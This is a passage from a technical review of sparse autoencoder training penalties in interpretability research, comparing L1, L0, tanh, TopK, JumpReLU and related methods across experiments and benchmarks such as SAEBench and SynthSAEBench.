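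| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

L1 SAEs shared 95–100% in every model. The other methods usually shared less, although Gated SAEs reached 99% on Llama-3.1-8B. The Gated results varied most from model to model. Two of them are less certain, because one run on Qwen diverged and the figure for Pythia-6.9B was sensitive to the level of sparsity. The JumpReLU thresholds followed a schedule, so those results may not apply to thresholds learned with an L0 penalty. In the example above, an L0 penalty would also favour one latent over two.

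Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on the sum of activations to other SAEs, because comparing training methods can't isolate the effect of L1. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the main direction changed by less than 1%. In Gated SAEs on GPT-2, it raised sharing from 11% to 98%.

Delisle and Tan also ran a more precise test on the Gated SAE, whose original L1 penalty applies only to the gate and so doesn't limit the strengths used in the reconstruction. They used a weaker version of the added penalty and let its gradient reach either only the parameters that set those strengths or only the encoder weights shared with the gate. Sharing was 89% when the gradient reached only the strength parameters and 10% when it reached only the shared encoder weights. So the benefit came from penalising the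 strengths themselves, which also causes shrinkage.

These results suggest that L1 had a useful side effect. Among equally accurate and sparse reconstructions, it favours those with the smallest total activation, which discourages latents that largely cancel one another. The same mechanism might help determine the directions of dense latents, which also share a subspace but differ in their individual directions, but the experiments did not test this.

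This explanation is incomplete, because the added penalty did not make the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 represent the main direction with a single latent. The number of latents partly aligned with that direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, different runs now learned similar ones, with 72% shared between runs instead of 3%. The penalty therefore seems to make training reach similar solutions more consistently, even when those solutions use many latents.

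Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the latents are correct, since two SAEs can make the same mistake. The dramatic figures also cover only the top of the ranking. But Delisle and Tan cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which L1 SAEs shared more of their latents overall than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity.

The TopK experiment indicates that a small magnitude penalty is enough when another mechanism provides the sparsity, so most of this benefit may be available with much less shrinkage than in a plain L1 SAE. Delisle and Tan also avoided the penalty altogether by removing the main direction from the activations before training a TopK SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside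 the main direction in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

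## How the penalties were compared, and how fairly

Comparing training losses doesn't show which penalty is better, because each penalty adds a different quantity to the loss. In the one-latent problem with a true coefficient of 1 and λ = 0.4, L1 gives an activation of 0.8 and a total loss of 0.36. L0 gives the correct activation of 1 and a loss of 0.40, so the worse reconstruction has the lower loss. With a true coefficient of 3, the L1 loss rises to 1.16, while the L0 loss is still 0.40.

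Anthropic pointed out in April 2024 that even two L1 losses are not comparable if λ differs. The team used the loss to compare SAEs of different widths and training lengths at a fixed λ of 5. It chose that λ separately, based on which value produced the most useful latents.

### Comparison at equal L0

The standard method varies λ or k to measure how fidelity changes with sparsity for each type of autoencoder, then compares their fidelity at equal L0. The score excludes the penalty itself. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200. Many other quality metrics also change with L0, so they need to be compared at equal L0 too.

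L0 is an unreliable measure for comparing penalties, though. In April 2024, Anthropic described cases where halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Based on interpolation between λ = 2 and λ = 5 in results the team also published for three kinds of activation, a 30% cut in L0 would normally raise the error by 18% to 34%. The narrower SAE would therefore look much better on a frontier plot, even though the penalty was the same.

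L0 counts the latents that fire but ignores how strongly they fire. Suppose 70 latents have an activation of 1 and 30 have an activation of 0.01. Removing the weak ones lowers L0 from 100 to 70 but the L1 sum only from 70.3 to 70. If the decoder vectors are orthogonal, the squared error rises by 0.003.

According to Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, SAEs often have many small activations that contribute little to reconstruction but inflate L0, probably because a linear encoder can't suppress them. Removing them improves L0 even if nothing else changes. In August 2024, Anthropic raised the concern that the newer SAE variants might have a better L0 only because they optimise it more directly than L1 does.

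A fair control would also plot the curve for an L1 SAE with a threshold applied after training. Riggs and Brinkmann's global threshold suggests that thresholding may provide some of a new penalty's advantage without changing the penalty.

Unequal tuning is harder to correct for. In June 2024, Anthropic compared L1 SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs but had tuned the L1 SAEs more, so that comparison probably understates the gains from the newer methods. A comparison can also overstate the gains, because a team has good reason to tune the method it proposes and may take its baseline from elsewhere. For example, Farrell's only L1 reference was an SAE that someone else had trained.

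Giving every method the same settings doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. In its August 2024 comparison, Anthropic combined the main change from each external paper with its own hyperparameters, which may suit some methods better than others. Karvonen and colleagues trained all methods on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and learning rate, but one practitioner's JumpReLU run with a narrow gradient window needed about four times that many tokens.

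### Better directions or only larger activations

A method can improve the frontier without finding better directions. Anthropic noted in June 2024 that reducing shrinkage may lower the squared error considerably while leaving the directions the same. In that case, correcting the activations of an ordinary L1 SAE would work just as well.

In the one-latent problem with λ = 0.4, L1 shrinks coefficients of 1 and 3 to 0.8 and 2.8, for a total squared error of 0.08. Dividing both activations by γ, which is about 0.92 here, lowers the error to 0.019, and adding 0.2 to every active latent removes it. Neither correction recovers a coefficient of 0.15, which L1 sets to zero, or changes the decoder vectors. Any remaining gap between a corrected L1 SAE and a newer method must therefore come from which latents are active or from their decoder directions.

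Wright and Sharkey proposed fine-tuning without a penalty. This minimizes only the reconstruction error, so activations can grow back to the size that fits the data. If the fine-tuning also changes the encoder, latents may start to fire on more inputs, so L0 has to be measured again. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe included no such fine-tuning.

The Gated SAE paper includes a more direct control. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an L1 SAE that they had trained on a one-layer language model, then learned only a scale and a shift for the strength of each latent. The frozen encoder still determined which latents were active. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage over L1, at least in that small model.

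Gao and colleagues allowed a more flexible correction, in which every activation could change separately instead of each latent having one scale and shift for all inputs. For each input, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the non-negative activations that minimised the squared error. This refitting raised the activations in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Reconstruction improved in both, so some of the gain came from correcting ordinary encoder errors. The refitted L1 SAEs still performed worse than TopK SAEs.

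These controls can't separate the choice of latents from the directions, because they keep the original choice. Google DeepMind tested the directions alone by discarding the encoder and finding new activations with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. It starts with no active latents and repeats these steps until it reaches a chosen L0:

1. Find the decoder vector that best matches the part of the input still unexplained, and make its latent active.
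2. Adjust the strengths of all active latents with one gradient step.
3. Set any negative activation to zero.

The same algorithm now chooses the latents and their strengths for every SAE, so differences in reconstruction reflect the decoders.

The team applied this test to L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer model with different values of λ. The best decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. Even at a much lower L0, that decoder reconstructed better than decoders from SAEs trained to be that sparse. A random decoder did very poorly. Results were similar at other sites and in larger models. The finding fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that training with too low an L0 distorts the directions.

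Google DeepMind also tried keeping the original encoder of an L1 SAE and retaining only the largest activations. With 20 latents kept, a decoder trained at an L0 of about 100 again beat one trained for an L0 of 20. These results suggest a stronger L1 baseline at low L0, so a new penalty tested at an L0 of 20 should have to beat this trimmed SAE as well as an L1 SAE trained at that sparsity. The experiment used only L1 SAEs, so it doesn't show which penalty learns the best directions.

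### Ratings by people and language models

SAEs can be compared by rating how interpretable their latents are. In Anthropic's blind test of June 2024, graders rated the consistency of 100 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They also rated complexity, from latents for a single token to latents with a rich theme across varied contexts. The test showed no discernible difference between L1, Gated and TopK SAEs.

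The graders did not see the weakest activations, because Gated and TopK SAEs have recognisable patterns there that would have revealed the source. This kept the test blind but hid the range where the methods differ most visibly.

A sample of 100 latents can detect only large differences. If 25 latents came from each of four SAEs and scores had a standard deviation of one point, the true difference between two SAEs would have to be about 0.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team considered its own error bars too narrow, because a few unintelligible latents can shift an average a lot.

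The human study in the JumpReLU paper was larger, with 405 ratings of latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, 135 for each of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK. The three methods received similar ratings. If raters find three quarters of latents interpretable, 135 ratings per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take almost 1,200 ratings per method.

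Random sampling also usually misses the latents that cause the most concern. Dense latents, which fired on more than 10% of tokens, were so rare in those SAEs that a random sample of 135 latents had less than a one-in-ten chance of including any. Similar average ratings are therefore almost no evidence of whether the dense latents are interpretable.

Automated scoring allows larger samples. One language model call explains a latent based on texts that activate it. Another uses the explanation to predict the latent's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

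Anthropic scored 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs in this way. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as an L1 SAE that was sparser but had a far larger reconstruction error. This is encouraging for the newer methods, because sparser SAEs often have more interpretable latents. However, Anthropic noted that the newer SAEs' activations may just be easier to predict, because far fewer of them are weak.

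For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 1,000 latents per SAE and included a randomly initialised SAE as a baseline. TopK had the highest average correlation, followed by JumpReLU and then Gated, though the differences were slight. The random baseline's score varied between layers and sites, so part of a score reflects the data rather than the quality of the SAE.

If correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3, samples of 1,000 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04, and samples of 225 can detect a difference of about 0.08. A detectable difference may still be misleading. Google DeepMind found that its explainer did very well on latents for single tokens but struggled with latents that depend on several earlier words. A penalty that produced more single-token latents could therefore score higher even if it lost some that depend on context. The team considered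 this a plausible risk but had not seen it happen.

### Anthropic's second look at tanh

In August 2024, Anthropic compared six kinds of SAE, including L1 and tanh, using two new tests. The SAEs had about 260,000 latents each, and Claude 3 Haiku was the judge.

The contrastive test uses pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The judge sees examples of a latent's activations and guesses which of the two sentences activates it. The sort test presents two latents and one text, and the judge guesses which latent the text activates more. The sort test is harder to pass if an SAE has several latents with nearly the same meaning.

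The team first checked which scores improved when L1 SAEs were made wider or trained for longer, and used only those scores. It then compared the methods at equal reconstruction error. All the newer variants did better than L1, but the differences among the newer variants were too small to interpret. The team concluded that the scores, which had responded to large improvements in the initial check, were probably not precise enough to detect small ones.

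The tanh penalty no longer had the problem that led Anthropic to abandon it in February 2024. The tanh SAEs had about as many dense latents as the other newer variants, and those latents were about as interpretable. Anthropic's best guess was that its April 2024 training recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no ablations. The problem had disappeared five months before the January 2025 recipe, so that recipe's learned thresholds are a less likely explanation for the tanh penalty's recovery.

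### SAEBench and the reliability of its metrics

SAEBench is the broadest comparison on language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. They covered L1, p-annealing, Gated SAEs, JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but not tanh, norm-ratio or fixed-p penalties. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct its input from nested subsets of its latents, which encourages general concepts in the smaller subsets.

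The team aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640. SAEs trained with a penalty could miss these targets, so the comparison uses curves rather than exactly matched pairs.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most methods were about equal, but p-annealing and L1 were still worse. P-annealing had done better in the board games, where it performed about as well as Gated SAEs. Karvonen was the first author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

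The other metrics produced different rankings. p-annealing consistently beat Gated SAEs on feature absorption, a failure in which a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. A latent for words beginning with S, for example, might not fire on "snake" because the snake latent already includes that information. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK but did best on absorption and several other metrics, most clearly at an L0 between 40 and 200.

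Three of the metrics need a short explanation:

- **RAVEL** tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity and leave others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. It measures how much the classifier improves when the latents for the unwanted concept are set to zero.
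- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** sets the latents for one class to zero and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

How far these rankings can be trusted depends on the metrics. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated each evaluation on the same SAE with five random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and checked three of the metrics on synthetic data with known directions. The table shows his findings beside the results for L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B.

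| Metric | L1 compared with the other methods | Reliability according to Chanin |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Worst | Reconstruction metrics can separate even similar SAEs |
| Absorption | Worst | Not audited |
| RAVEL | Worst | The combined score has little noise |
| SCR | Worst | Fails several checks |
| TPP | Worst | Fails several checks |
| Probing with one latent | Best, at an L0 above 200 | Differences below 0.035 between single runs are unreliable |
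| Unlearning | Comparable | Not audited |

SCR and TPP both gave misleading scores. On the synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE built with the true directions and activations. TPP with 10 latents removed had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both metrics with 500 latents removed fell as training progressed. Without SCR and TPP, the evidence against L1 in SAEBench is narrower, though it still includes reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL.

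L1's lead in sparse probing with a single latent is also uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues found that all methods scored within a narrow range, so the lead may be partly noise.

Small changes to a method are especially hard to rank. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one hyperparameter, each from three random seeds. The variants differed by clearly more than chance would explain on only 7 of 34 metrics. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Changing p from 0.5 to 0.7 may well be a similarly small change, in which case one training run per setting would not be enough to choose between them.

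Results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, reconstruction trends were similar to those on Gemma 2 2B, but patterns in metrics based on labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents many of those concepts only weakly.

### Tests with known features

With synthetic data, researchers know which concepts an SAE should find. *SynthSAEBench* generates 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 concept directions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Each vector contains 34 concepts on average. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, too few to represent every concept, because real SAEs are probably also too small to represent every concept in a language model.

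The benchmark matches L0 much more closely than most comparisons do. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller raises λ by up to 0.03% after a batch if the smoothed L0 is above the target and lowers it if L0 is below. The adjustments are much smaller when L0 is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five seeds at each L0 between 15 and 45.

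Two scores used to compare the SAEs don't depend on reconstruction. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the true direction it is paired with, using the one-to-one pairing that gives the best overall match. Because MCC depends only on the decoder directions, shrunken activations do not lower it directly. F1 measures whether latents fire exactly when their concepts are present.

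Reconstruction was again a poor guide to concept recovery. *SynthSAEBench* reports the best reconstruction for Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, much as gradient pursuit does, but their MCC and F1 were poor. When the concept directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the concepts worse, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor reconstruction.

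JumpReLU, which uses an L0 penalty, and BatchTopK, which limits L0 directly, scored nearly the same on all three measures. L1 did poorly on every measure in a version of the data with deeper hierarchies. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each concept vary much more from input to input, L1 had the best MCC of all methods, which they could not explain. The result shows that L1 can learn comparatively good directions even where it reconstructs poorly.

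The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, whereas simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. The data consists of linear directions by design, so real language models are probably harder, because some of their concepts may not be single directions.

*SynthSAEBench* covers only two penalties, L1 and L0. The board games, the other main test with known answers, add p-annealing. No test with known answers on a comparable scale includes a tanh penalty or an Lp penalty with p fixed below one.

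### Which penalties have been compared

Most of the replacements have been tested mainly against L1. Ranking them by their improvement over L1 would be unreliable, because the L1 baselines differ across studies in model, training length and tuning. If one penalty cuts the error by 20% relative to L1 in one study and another cuts it by 30% in a different study, the second may look better only because its baseline was weaker. The last column of the table lists comparisons that appear to be missing from the published work.

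| Penalty | Compared directly with | Apparently never compared with |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weighted by decoder norm | Unit-norm L1, on the gate of Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | Unit-norm L1 in plain SAEs at equal L0 |
| L1/L2 ratio | No penalty and off-support L1, in TopK SAEs on image models (Jacquier and colleagues); L1 on OthelloGPT, using the squared ratio | Any other penalty on a model of ordinary text |
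| Fixed p below one | L1 on Pythia-70M (Riggs and Brinkmann) | p-annealing, tanh, L0 |
| p-annealing | L1 and Gated SAEs on board games; L1, L0, Gated and TopK SAEs in SAEBench | Fixed p, tanh |
| tanh | L1 and other SAE variants (Anthropic); f/(f + ε) on GPT-2 small (Farrell) | Fixed p, p-annealing, L0 with the same activation function |
| f/(f + ε) | One L1 SAE and tanh on GPT-2 small (Farrell) | Fixed p, p-annealing, L0 |
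| Sigmoid | L1 on OthelloGPT | Any other penalty on a model of ordinary text |
| L0 with JumpReLU | Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B (Rajamanoharan and colleagues); L1 in SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench* | Fixed p; L1 with the same activation function, apart from one informal report |
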